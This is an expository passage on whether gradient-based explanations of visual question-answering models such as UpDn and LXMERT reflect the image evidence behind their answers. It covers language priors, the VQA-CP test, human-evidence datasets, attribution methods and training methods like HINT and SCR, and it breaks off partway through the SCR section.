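# Do gradient-based explanations of visual question-answering models show the evidence used?

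## What would it mean for a model to answer from the evidence in an image?

In visual question answering (VQA), a model takes an image and a natural-language question about it, such as "What colour are the bananas?", and returns a short answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the free-form version, in which people may ask anything about a picture. They released about 0.25 million images with 0.76 million questions and 10 million answers, and named helping people with impaired sight as one use. Ten people answered each question. A model's answer should count as correct if at least three of them gave the same answer, as Reich (2024) explains in *The Role of Visual Grounding in Visual Question Answering Generalization*.

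That score depends on the answer alone. A person who hears the question finds the bananas and looks at them, but a model can get the same score in other ways. Researchers therefore also study visual grounding, a model's reliance on image content relevant to the question. They sometimes use gradient-based explanations, which score each part of the image by how strongly the model's score for the answer responds to small changes in that part. Whether such an explanation shows the evidence behind an answer depends partly on how the model gets from the image to the answer.

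### From image regions to an answer

Most experiments on this subject use the Bottom-Up Top-Down attention model, or UpDn. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) describes the model, which won that year's VQA Challenge. It works in four steps.

An object detector first draws boxes around objects and other salient areas. Anderson and colleagues trained it on Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 densely annotated photographs, to recognise 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes. For each box, the detector produces a vector vᵢ of 2,048 numbers, and the box and its vector together are called a region. An image yields up to 100 regions, though using only the top 36 works almost as well. The detector stays fixed while the rest of the model learns, so any image information that affects an answer has to pass through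 these vectors.

Next, a recurrent network reads the question, up to 14 words of it, and turns it into a single vector q. The model then compares each region with the question and gives it an attention weight:

aᵢ = wᵀ f([vᵢ, q]),  α = softmax(a),  v̂ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Here f is a small learned layer and w is a learned vector. The softmax turns the raw scores aᵢ into positive weights αᵢ that add up to one, and v̂ is the weighted average of the region vectors. If the banana region gets a weight of 0.8, its vector dominates the average.

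The last step combines picture and question and scores the candidate answers:

h = f_q(q) ∘ f_v(v̂),  p(y) = σ(W f_o(h))

Here ∘ means elementwise multiplication, and σ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. The candidate answers are the 3,129 that occur more than eight times in the training data, and the model returns the one with the highest score.

The question enters this calculation twice, once to set the weights and once in the final product. A high attention weight on the bananas therefore does not guarantee that the bananas affected the answer. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to training the attention weights directly, because the layers after the attention step can still operate without using the visual content.

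Several studies repeat their tests on a second model, LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019). It takes 36 regions from the same kind of fixed detector and adds the position of each box, which UpDn does not use. Instead of one weighted average, it uses stacks of transformer layers that repeatedly update each word or region with a weighted mixture of others. Nine layers process only the words, five process only the regions, and five more let words draw on regions and regions on words. Tan and Bansal pretrained the model on 9.18 million pairs of images and sentences, with tasks such as filling in hidden words, identifying hidden objects and deciding whether a sentence matches a picture. They then tuned it for VQA, where it reached 72.5%, against 70.4% for the best comparable earlier system. Because LXMERT has so many layers, it has no single set of attention weights that could be read as showing which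 regions it relies on. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, give this as one reason to measure reliance in other ways.

### Guessing from the question

A model asked what colour bananas are can answer "yellow" without using the image, and it will usually be right. This is an example of a language prior, the tendency of certain answers to follow certain question wordings. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that training favours this prior because the link between the words is easier to learn than the link to the image. The words "colour", "banana" and "yellow" are the same every time, while bananas in photographs vary in shape, lighting and ripeness.

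A model can often answer correctly by guessing from the question's wording alone. VQA v2, the second edition of the VQA dataset, pairs most questions with two similar images that have different answers, to make the wording less informative. Even so, a model that received only the question scored 44.3% on its test set, where Anderson and colleagues' combination of 30 UpDn models scored 70.3%. The test was in-distribution, which means that its answer frequencies matched those in training, so guesses that were often right in training were often right in the test too.

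In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors"), an out-of-distribution test on which a model would not do well by giving the most common training answer to each type of question. They pooled the public training and validation questions and grouped those with the same opening words and the same answer, such as all "what sport" questions answered "tennis". Each group went whole into either the training set or the test set. A greedy procedure chose training groups that covered the words in the test groups, until the test set held about a third of the data. A model can still learn what skiing looks like from questions that open differently, but it cannot learn that "what sport" tends to go with "skiing". In the first version, the most frequent answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The second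 version, made from VQA v2, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Agrawal and colleagues did not alter the distribution of the images.

A rule that always gives the most common training answer for a question's opening words scored 32.1% on ordinary VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. The second score stayed above zero because the people who supplied the answers sometimes disagreed. Scores also fell for models given the image, from 59.7% to 36.3% for the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge and from 52.0% to 25.0% for a widely used attention model.

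Hudson and Manning (2019) object in *GQA* that this test penalises models, "maybe unjustly", for learning real regularities in their training data, since an educated guess is legitimate in the absence of other information. But the models did have other information, because they were given the image. The objection is stronger against treating VQA-CP scores as a direct measure of grounding, which later work disputes for different reasons.

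A model can also use the image but rely on the wrong part of it. Reich and colleagues require both that the image affect the answer and that the part affecting it be relevant. A model that answers "yellow" for every banana fails the first requirement. A model that answers "green" for a bunch of green bananas because the market stand behind them has a green awning meets the first requirement but fails the second, even though its answer is correct. Reich illustrates this kind of failure with a case from Gupta and colleagues (2022), in which changing a ball that was irrelevant to the question changed the model's answer. Testing with a blank image would expose the model that ignores the picture, but detecting the model that uses the awning requires altering the awning while leaving the bananas unchanged.

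### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose an explanation method marks the bananas as the most important region. That looks right to a person, but it may not reflect what happened inside the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that researchers do harm when they confuse the two. They were writing about language processing. In VQA, a plausible explanation is in practice one that agrees with what people consider the relevant evidence, and a faithful one correctly identifies what the answer depended on.

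The market stand gives four cases:

| Region the explanation ranks highest | What the answer depended on | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | Bananas | Yes | Yes |
| Bananas | The wording of the question | Yes | No |
| Awning | Awning | No | Yes |
| Awning | Bananas | No | No |

Suppose a model is asked the colour of the bananas in a photo that also shows an awning. The worst explanation for a user highlights the bananas when the model answered from the question's wording, because it inspires trust in a model that didn't need the picture. Rankings of regions are especially prone to this, since some region always ranks first, even when none affected the answer. If the model used the awning, an explanation that highlights the awning looks bad but is exactly what an engineer would want to see. That same explanation would discredit a sound answer if the model had used the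 bananas. Whether the answer is correct is a separate question, since a model can rely on the right region and still misread the colour.

Someone who compares the highlighted region with the photograph can fill in only the "plausible" column of the table. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject human-made labels of the right evidence as a standard, because the labels describe what a model should have done, and an explanation has to account for wrong answers as well. Nor does better performance by users who see the explanations show that the explanations are faithful. In an example they invent, a method highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when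 it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the errors even though every explanation would be false.

The remaining option is to intervene on the input by erasing the part that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the answer changes. This test assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers rely on this assumption, without endorsing it themselves. It would be doubtful for a VQA question such as "Are the napkin and the cup the same colour?", where the importance of each object depends on the other.

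They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it goes wrong. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Where the records of human evidence come from

Researchers need a record of the image regions people use, either to check plausibility or to train a model to use the same regions. Four datasets supply most of these records, and each defines the evidence differently.

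Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, gave online workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only as much of the picture as someone else would need to answer the question. Their dataset, VQA-HAT, has maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation questions. (Selvaraju and colleagues, who later used the maps for training, give a lower figure of 40,554, or about 6% of the VQA dataset.) A second group, shown only the partly sharpened pictures, answered with 78.7% accuracy, close to the 80.0% for the original photographs, so the maps capture nearly everything a person needs. They may well capture more, because workers had to search a blurred scene and sharpened some irrelevant areas on the way. A map that covers a cat and half the sofa works as well for naming the animal as one that covers only the cat.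 And because the workers knew the correct answer, the maps don't show what would count as evidence for an incorrect one.

Das and colleagues used these maps to test whether models and people attend to the same places. They reduced each map to a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the cells and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Two attention models of the time, both older than UpDn, scored between 0.25 and 0.26 against the human maps. Maps from two different people correlated at 0.62. A program that predicts where people look when they view a picture with no question in mind scored 0.50, higher than either model.

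Much of that last figure comes from the middle of the frame, where photographers tend to put their subjects and people tend to look. When Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with a simple central blob, the question-free program fell to −0.06 and the models to between 0.04 and 0.11. This suggests the models had picked up a little that was specific to the question. These results concern only plausibility, because a model whose attention matched the human maps perfectly could still have answered from the question's wording.

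The agreement also depends heavily on what the model can attend to. Hudson and Manning measured how much of a model's attention fell on the regions relevant to each question in their GQA dataset. They found 78% for UpDn, which attends over detected objects, and 43% for models that attend over a uniform grid of image features. Their measure is not comparable with a rank correlation, but the size of the gap suggests that some of the poor agreement in 2016 came from coarse image features. Although most of its attention fell on relevant regions, UpDn answered only 49.7% of the GQA questions correctly.

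GQA's evidence labels come from annotation rather than human behaviour. Each of its 113,018 photographs has a scene graph, which lists the objects in the picture with their boxes, attributes and relations. Hudson and Manning used templates to generate 22.7 million questions from these graphs, then cut them to a balanced set of 1.7 million with more even answer frequencies. Because a program wrote each question from the graph, the dataset can link words in the question and answer to boxes in the image. This makes GQA by far the largest source of region labels. However, the questions are phrased artificially, and the labels can be no more accurate than the scene graphs. Reich notes that a large majority of the questions have these links, so some have none. Questions with the answer "no" are also hard to label, because if there is no bag to the right of the door, no box in the image can contain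 it.

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) presents VQA-X, a dataset in which people justify answers in words. It has 41,817 written justifications for 32,886 question-answer pairs, but only 6,000 drawn outlines of the evidence, all in the validation and test sets. Anyone who wants region labels for training has to derive them from the sentences, which may mention things that have no clear place in the picture. Park and colleagues also left out questions they thought too trivial to explain, such as "What is the color of the banana?", which excluded some of the questions where a language prior is strongest. The outlines are tighter than the VQA-HAT maps, which Park and colleagues criticise for including areas that workers had uncovered by chance.

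The most exact labels come from artificial pictures. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered 10,000 scenes of three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface. Because a program places every object, the pixels belonging to each one are known. For 39,761 simple questions, such as the material of the one tiny cyan sphere, only one object is relevant, and the mask of relevant pixels covers just that object. The other 100,000 questions involve counting, comparison or spatial relations, and Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define relevance for these. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the narrowest mask covers only the cube, a wider one adds the objects to its left, and the widest adds everything that any intermediate step of the question picks out. The dataset includes all three, so the same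 explanation can score well against one mask and poorly against another.

They treat the masks as ground truth for explanations, arguing that a uniform background carries no information, so the answer must come from the objects. That argument fails for photographs, where a setting such as a kitchen or a beach provides a lot of information about which objects are likely to be there. Even in the rendered scenes, it only shows where the information is, and a model that answers some questions by a shortcut may not have used that information.

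## What does a gradient-based explanation measure?

To compare a model with a human record of the evidence, researchers need a number from the model for each image region. Gradient-based methods get this number by holding the question and the trained model fixed and calculating how fast the score of one answer changes as the region's vector changes.

### From the gradient to a score for each region

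Let s be the score UpDn computes for one candidate answer, just before σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of s with respect to a region vector vᵢ has 2,048 components, one for each number in the vector. Component d, ∂s/∂v_id, is the change in s per unit change in v_id, for a very small change with everything else held fixed. One backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, computes all of these components.

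*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used this gradient to explain image classifiers. The paper starts from a linear model, s = wᵀx + b, where the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but it is approximately linear very close to a given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient therefore changes the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object in question.

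Grad-CAM applies the same idea deeper inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, objected that earlier pixel-level maps looked nearly the same whichever class they were supposed to explain. They turned to the last convolutional layer, because it represents high-level content and still keeps track of position. Its output is a stack of coarse grids called channels, and each channel Aᵏ records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all Z places to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU operation):

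βₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂s/∂Aᵏ (summed over places),  L = ReLU(Σₖ βₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose there are two channels, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A location where the channels have values 2 and 1 scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. A location with values 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only the features that raise the answer's score, and without it the maps also highlighted other objects. They made a second map from the negated gradient to find evidence against an answer.

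Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the method on a VQA model without an attention mechanism. In an example they chose, the question was "What color is the firehydrant?" The map for "red" highlighted the red lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. Over the validation questions in VQA-HAT, the maps had a rank correlation of 0.136 with human attention maps. Selvaraju and colleagues considered this surprisingly good for a model that had not been trained to locate anything. The correlation is above chance but well below what Das and colleagues had found for attention models.

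A third method, gradient times input, multiplies each component of the gradient by the value of the input there. For the linear score s = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, the gradient ranks x₁ first, 3 to 1, because a small change to x₁ affects the score more, while the product ranks x₂ first, 10 to 3, because x₂ contributes most of the score. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero, so the method implicitly compares the input with an all-zero one. Arras and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as a variation on gradient times input in which the gradient is first averaged over the image.

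UpDn works with regions instead of a grid, so the VQA studies needed a version for regions. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM for their training method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning). They simply add up the components of the gradient:

Sᵢ = Σ_d ∂s/∂v_id

This is the region's sensitivity for the chosen answer. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, use the same sum and present it as Grad-CAM with two changes. They remove the ReLU because it would set negative gradients to zero, and a negative gradient is useful evidence against an answer. They also stop weighting the gradient by the features, because a weighted score reflects only the attributes an object already has and ignores others that might appear in the test data.

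The second change affects what the score means. Suppose, as a simplification, that one component of a region vector records how yellow the object is, and that it is 0 for a green banana. Multiplying by the input removes this component from the score for "yellow", however strongly the model would react if the banana were yellow. The plain gradient keeps the component, which makes sense when the goal is to train a model to respond to the banana under new conditions. It is less suitable for explaining what produced this particular answer, because the score then includes the effect of properties absent from the picture.

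Their formula also drops Grad-CAM's averaging over positions, so each region's score depends on its own gradient alone.

### Cancellation

Adding up 2,048 positive and negative numbers can hide a strong response. Here are two regions with only two components each:

| | Gradient | Sum | Largest magnitude | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | (0.6, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
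| Region B | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The answer's score responds much more strongly to region A, yet the summed score ranks region B first. The sum measures only the effect of raising every component of the region vector by the same amount. If each component rises by 0.01, the answer's score rises by 0.001 for region A and 0.003 for region B. If the first component rises by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.01, the answer's score rises by 0.011 for region A and 0.001 for region B. Wu and Mooney say that gradients show how small changes in any direction affect the prediction, which is true of the full gradient but not of the sum.

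There is no obvious reason to prefer that direction. The components of a detector's output have no natural sign, so an engineer could reverse the sign of the second component in every region, and of the weights applied to it, without changing the model's answers. Region A's gradient would become (0.6, 0.5) and its sum would rise from 0.1 to 1.1. Gradient times input would not change, because the input and its gradient would both switch sign. Removing the ReLU also only partly achieves what Wu and Mooney wanted. Negative evidence now counts, but it can cancel positive evidence within a region, leaving a score close to that of a region that doesn't affect the answer.

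A low summed score is ambiguous, since the model may be insensitive to the region or may respond to it strongly in opposite directions that cancel in the sum. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude across a pixel's colour channels, which avoids cancellation but does not show whether a change would raise or lower the model's score. Arras and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on how to combine channels. They tried ten ways and reported whichever worked best for each explanation method and measure.

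### Saturation and the choice of baseline

A gradient measures how a model's score responds to small changes in the current input. If the score has levelled off near that input, the gradient is small even when the evidence is decisive. Suppose a model's confidence in an answer is σ(4(v₁ + v₂)), where σ is the logistic function and v₁ and v₂ each represent one image region. When both values are 1, the confidence is about 0.9997 and the gradient with respect to each value is only about 0.0013, yet setting both values to 0 would lower the confidence to 0.5.

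| | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Both regions present | 0.9997 |
| One region set to 0 | 0.982 |
| Both regions set to 0 | 0.5 |

Removing both regions leaves the model with even odds, but the gradient for each is only 4 × 0.9997 × 0.0003, or about 0.001, so a reader could wrongly conclude that they hardly matter. Removing one region at a time also understates their importance. Confidence falls by less than 0.02 because the remaining region is enough to support the answer.

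The final σ causes the problem in this example. Before σ, the score is 4(v₁ + v₂), and its gradient is 4 for each region. This is one reason to differentiate the raw score. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) also sums the gradient over a region's components, but it uses the raw score, for numerical stability, whereas Wu and Mooney write their formula in terms of the model's confidence.

Using the raw score doesn't help when the levelling off happens inside the network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example with two inputs and a hidden unit h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), where the output is 1 − h. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are zero. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Something similar could easily happen in UpDn,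 because several of its regions can show the same object. Wu and Mooney's version discards a box as a duplicate only if it overlaps a box of the same category by more than 70%, so two boxes around one bunch of bananas can both be kept.

Gradient times input can miss an input's contribution in the same way, and it can also overstate one. In another of Shrikumar and colleagues' examples, a unit outputs zero until its input passes 10, and then the output rises by as much as the input does. When the input is just above 10, the output is almost zero, but gradient times input assigns the input a contribution of slightly more than 10.

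Integrated gradients deal with both problems by looking at more than one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and add up the gradients along the way:

IG_d = (x_d − x′_d) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_d dt

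Here F is the output to be explained, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the two-region example with a baseline of zero, the total is 0.9997 − 0.5, and each region gets half of it, about 0.25, compared with 0.001 from the plain gradient.

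Completeness guarantees that the contributions add up, but their values still depend on the baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that with a black baseline, black pixels can never appear important, because x_d − x′_d is zero for them. That would be a serious fault for a question about the colour of a black cat. It is even less clear how to represent "absence" for region vectors, since a vector of zeros need not correspond to any picture.

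The model also produces an output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the contributions can be read as shares of the whole score. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) shows that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a completely black image. A VQA model given a blank image can also base its answer on the question. Suppose it gives "yellow" a confidence of 0.85 for a blank image and 0.90 for the real one. Integrated gradients then divide only 0.05 among the regions, which correctly reflects how little the real image added. But rescaling these contributions into a heatmap or reducing them to a ranking hides the small total, so they appear to account for the whole answer.

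Expected gradients replace the single baseline with many. Erion and colleagues draw x′ at random from the training data and t at random between 0 and 1, and take the average:

EG_d = E[(x_d − x′_d) × ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_d]

One reason to use expected gradients in training is that they take less computation than integrated gradients. Training a model on its own integrated gradients would require many extra gradient calculations at every step, and Erion and colleagues cite a case in which training took up to 30 times as long. With expected gradients, one random draw per example is enough, because the errors average out over training. Ying and colleagues adapted the method to image regions in VQA, although their printed formula subtracts the input x from the baseline x′, which would reverse the sign of every attribution. In training they used one fixed baseline, a vector of negative ones,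 so their version is closer to integrated gradients estimated from random points on the path between baseline and input.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply new sets of conditions that do single the method out. Even a sound uniqueness proof supports the method only if one accepts the conditions. Intuition sometimes offers little guidance, as in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues where the output is the smaller of two inputs. With the inputs at 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input. A rival method based on Shapley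 values, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two somewhat subjective, and acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between inputs, which questions comparing two objects depend on.

### Which answer does the map explain?

Each of UpDn's candidate answers has its own gradient, so researchers must choose which answer to explain. Arras et al. and Ying et al. explain the answer the model predicted, while HINT explains the correct answer, even when the model predicted another. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju et al. say they chose the correct answer because the human maps cover only correct answers and because it is hard to say what would count as good evidence for a wrong one.

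Computing the map for the correct answer is reasonable in training, since the human maps and the gradients then concern the same answer. It causes trouble when someone reads the map as an explanation of what the model did. The maps for the correct answer and the model's answer are the same when the model is right, but when it is wrong, the correct-answer map describes an answer the model rejected. Wrong answers are common on VQA-CP, where UpDn scored only 39.5% in Selvaraju and colleagues' tests. Outside a test, producing a correct-answer map also requires already knowing the answer.

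Wu and Mooney give an example in which a man is eating a banana. When asked what he is eating, UpDn outputs "hot dog", a much more common answer in the training data. The map for "banana" highlights the banana, but so does the map for "hot dog". The model is using the relevant region to support the wrong answer, and someone who checks only the map for "banana" would miss this.

Suppose, for example, that the banana region has a sensitivity of 0.4 for "banana" and 0.7 for "hot dog". The model chooses between the two by comparing their scores, so its choice depends on the difference, s(hot dog) − s(banana). Sensitivities subtract in the same way, so the region's sensitivity for this difference is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A small uniform increase in the region's components would therefore raise the score of "hot dog" more than that of "banana". The sensitivity of 0.4 for "banana" is not enough on its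 own to determine which answer wins.

All three fire hydrant maps look sensible, but the model gave only one answer, so at most one map can explain it. The others show which parts of the picture would affect the scores of answers the model did not choose.

### What gradients include that attention weights leave out

UpDn already produces a number for each region, its attention weight αᵢ, and one might ask why anybody needs gradients as well. Applying the chain rule to the model's equations shows how the two are related. Write g for the gradient of the answer's score with respect to v̂, the weighted average of the region vectors. Then

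∂s/∂vᵢ = αᵢ [g + (g · (vᵢ − v̂)) ∂aᵢ/∂vᵢ]

The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the region's content while the attention weights stay the same. The second is the effect of the resulting shift in attention. The region's attention weight multiplies both terms, so a region that gets almost no attention will usually have a small gradient too. A region that gets a lot of attention can still have a small gradient, because the gradient also depends on g, which describes how the layers after the attention step respond to the picture.

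Suppose those later layers give "yellow" the same score whatever v̂ contains. Then g is zero, and so is the gradient for every region. The attention weights still add up to one, and most of the weight may be on the bananas, so the attention map doesn't show that the model answered from the question's wording.

This is why Selvaraju and colleagues objected to training the attention weights directly and chose gradients, which depend on every layer between the region and the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues had made a similar point about language models, in which a word can influence the output through the network's memory as well as through attention. When Selvaraju and colleagues trained another version of UpDn to match its attention weights to the human maps, it scored 39.4% on VQA-CP, essentially the same as the 39.5% without that training. In their masking tests, gradients tracked the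 effect of hiding a region more closely than attention weights did. Ying and colleagues also dropped attention weights after early experiments went badly.

Still, a gradient through every layer is a local measurement. In the example above, a g of zero means the later layers ignore the picture, but saturation can also bring g close to zero when the picture was decisive. Ranking regions makes such small gradients harder to notice, since sensitivities of 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 give the same order as 3, 2 and 1.

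## How are models trained to match their gradients to human evidence?

A model's sensitivity to an image region depends on its weights, so training can change it. Given a record of the regions people use to answer a question, an engineer can add a term to the training loss that grows when the model's sensitivities disagree with that record. Researchers hope that a model trained this way will also base its answers on the right evidence. Most of this work was done between 2017 and 2021 on models far weaker than today's, so the accuracy figures are outdated. The training objectives still matter because later criticism concerns what they reward.

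### Penalising gradients on irrelevant inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added such a term to ordinary classifiers. For each training example n, a person marks the input components that should not matter: A_nd is 1 if component d is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Where ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and θ stands for the network's weights, the loss is

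L = −Σ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last is a common penalty on large weights. The middle sum, which is new, grows with the gradient at every marked component and is unaffected by gradients at the others.

Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant inputs instead, because even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the example lies far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked inputs, since human marks may be imprecise.

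Ross and colleagues' clearest test used pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, while the same network scored 96% on digits without squares. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy returned to about 96%. In another test, they added four measurements of iris flowers to breast cancer records, so that either set of numbers could predict the class. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, but a network trained with the penalty scored almost the same with or without them.

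These tests measure behaviour, so they are good evidence that a gradient penalty can change what a network relies on. They are also easy cases, because the location of the misleading input is known and a simple alternative rule is available. In VQA, the main alternative to using the relevant region is guessing from the wording of the question, which a penalty on image regions does not prevent. For example, a model penalised for relying on the awning in the market photograph can still guess "yellow" from the word "bananas". If the model ignores the picture, its gradient is zero at every region, so the penalty is also zero.

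The weight λ₁ is also hard to choose. Engineers normally pick such weights by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but here those data contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the loss for wrong answers.

A small gradient at the training examples also does not ensure a small gradient between them. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) illustrates this with points in a plane where only the horizontal position should matter. The penalty makes the class boundary almost vertical at every training point, but the boundary still bends elsewhere unless the model is heavily smoothed. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses this by penalising the largest gradient within a small distance of each example. Finding that maximum exactly is intractable for complex networks, so the method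 approximates it.

### HINT and the human ranking

HINT starts from an UpDn model that has already learned to answer questions, and then fine-tunes it. Selvaraju and colleagues first convert each VQA-HAT map into one human importance score per region. They take the average value of the map inside the region's box, E_in, and the average outside it, E_out, and compute

Hᵢ = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

A box with an average of 0.6 inside and 0.15 outside scores 0.8. A box no more highlighted than its surroundings scores 0.5.

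This formula can favor large boxes, so a box around the whole market stand could score higher than one around a single banana. Any box that encloses everything the worker sharpened has an E_out of zero and scores 1, no matter what else it contains. For example, if a worker evenly sharpened a fifth of the picture and nothing else, a box twice that size enclosing the whole sharpened area would score 1, while a box around only a quarter of the sharpened area would score about 0.86.

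On the model's side, HINT uses the summed gradient Sᵢ for the correct answer. Human scores lie between 0 and 1 and sensitivities can be any number, so Selvaraju and colleagues compare only the order of the regions. They search all pairs of regions for those that the model ranks the other way round from people, and add up the gaps:

L_rank = Σ |Sⱼ − Sᵢ|, over all pairs with Hᵢ > Hⱼ but Sᵢ < Sⱼ

An image with 36 regions has 630 pairs. Three regions are enough to see how the loss works:

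| Region | Human score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

People rank region 1 above regions 2 and 3, but the model is more sensitive to region 2 than to region 1 by 0.3, and more sensitive to region 3 than to region 1 by 0.2. The model ranks regions 2 and 3 in the right order, so that pair adds nothing and the ranking loss is 0.5.

This loss is (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₁). It falls by 0.02 when S₁ rises by 0.01, and by 0.01 when either S₂ or S₃ falls by 0.01. HINT therefore reduces the model's sensitivity to regions 2 and 3 equally strongly, although people found region 2 much more relevant than region 3.

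The complete objective adds the ordinary loss for wrong answers:

L_HINT = L_rank + λ L_task, with λ = 10 for VQA

Selvaraju and colleagues include the task loss so that the model keeps its ability to answer. The task loss is also needed because a model can reduce the ranking loss without correcting the order of its sensitivities. If every sensitivity in the table shrank to a hundredth of its value, the ranking loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.005 with the order unchanged. A model that ignores the picture has zero sensitivities and therefore zero ranking loss. Only the task loss discourages that solution, and it does so weakly when guesses from the question's wording are usually right in training.

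### Differentiating twice

To reduce a loss, training needs to know how the loss changes with each weight in the network. The task loss depends on the answer's score s, so one derivative is enough. The ranking loss depends on Sᵢ, which is already a derivative of s, and its update therefore needs second derivatives:

∂Sᵢ/∂θ = Σ_d ∂²s / (∂θ ∂v_id)

In a toy model, a region has one component v and the score is s = a·b·v, where a is a weight in an early layer and b is a weight in a late one. The region's sensitivity is ab, which is 0.1 when a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. At these values, the sensitivity rises by 0.2 per unit of a and 0.5 per unit of b, so an update that increases it will adjust both layers. An attention weight computed before the late layer would not depend on b, so training that attention weight would not change b.

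HINT updates every trainable layer, from the attention weights to the last layer before the answer. It cannot improve the region vectors because the detector that produces them is fixed.

The software computes the sensitivities with one backward pass, records that calculation, and differentiates through it in another pass, so each training step takes more computation. *CAMAL* (2026), which uses object masks to supervise Grad-CAM maps in image classifiers, notes that most such methods extract the map for one example at a time, which scales badly when every training step needs new maps. It reformulates the calculation to handle a whole batch at once.

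### SCR and the penalty on wrong answers

Wu and Mooney thought that HINT was too strict in training models to match the exact order of 36 regions. That order is partly noise, because human maps also highlight objects next to the important one. Wu and Mooney's method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), replaces the ranking with a set I of possibly influential objects, normally six. They assume only that the set includes the most relevant object, so the others may be irrelevant.

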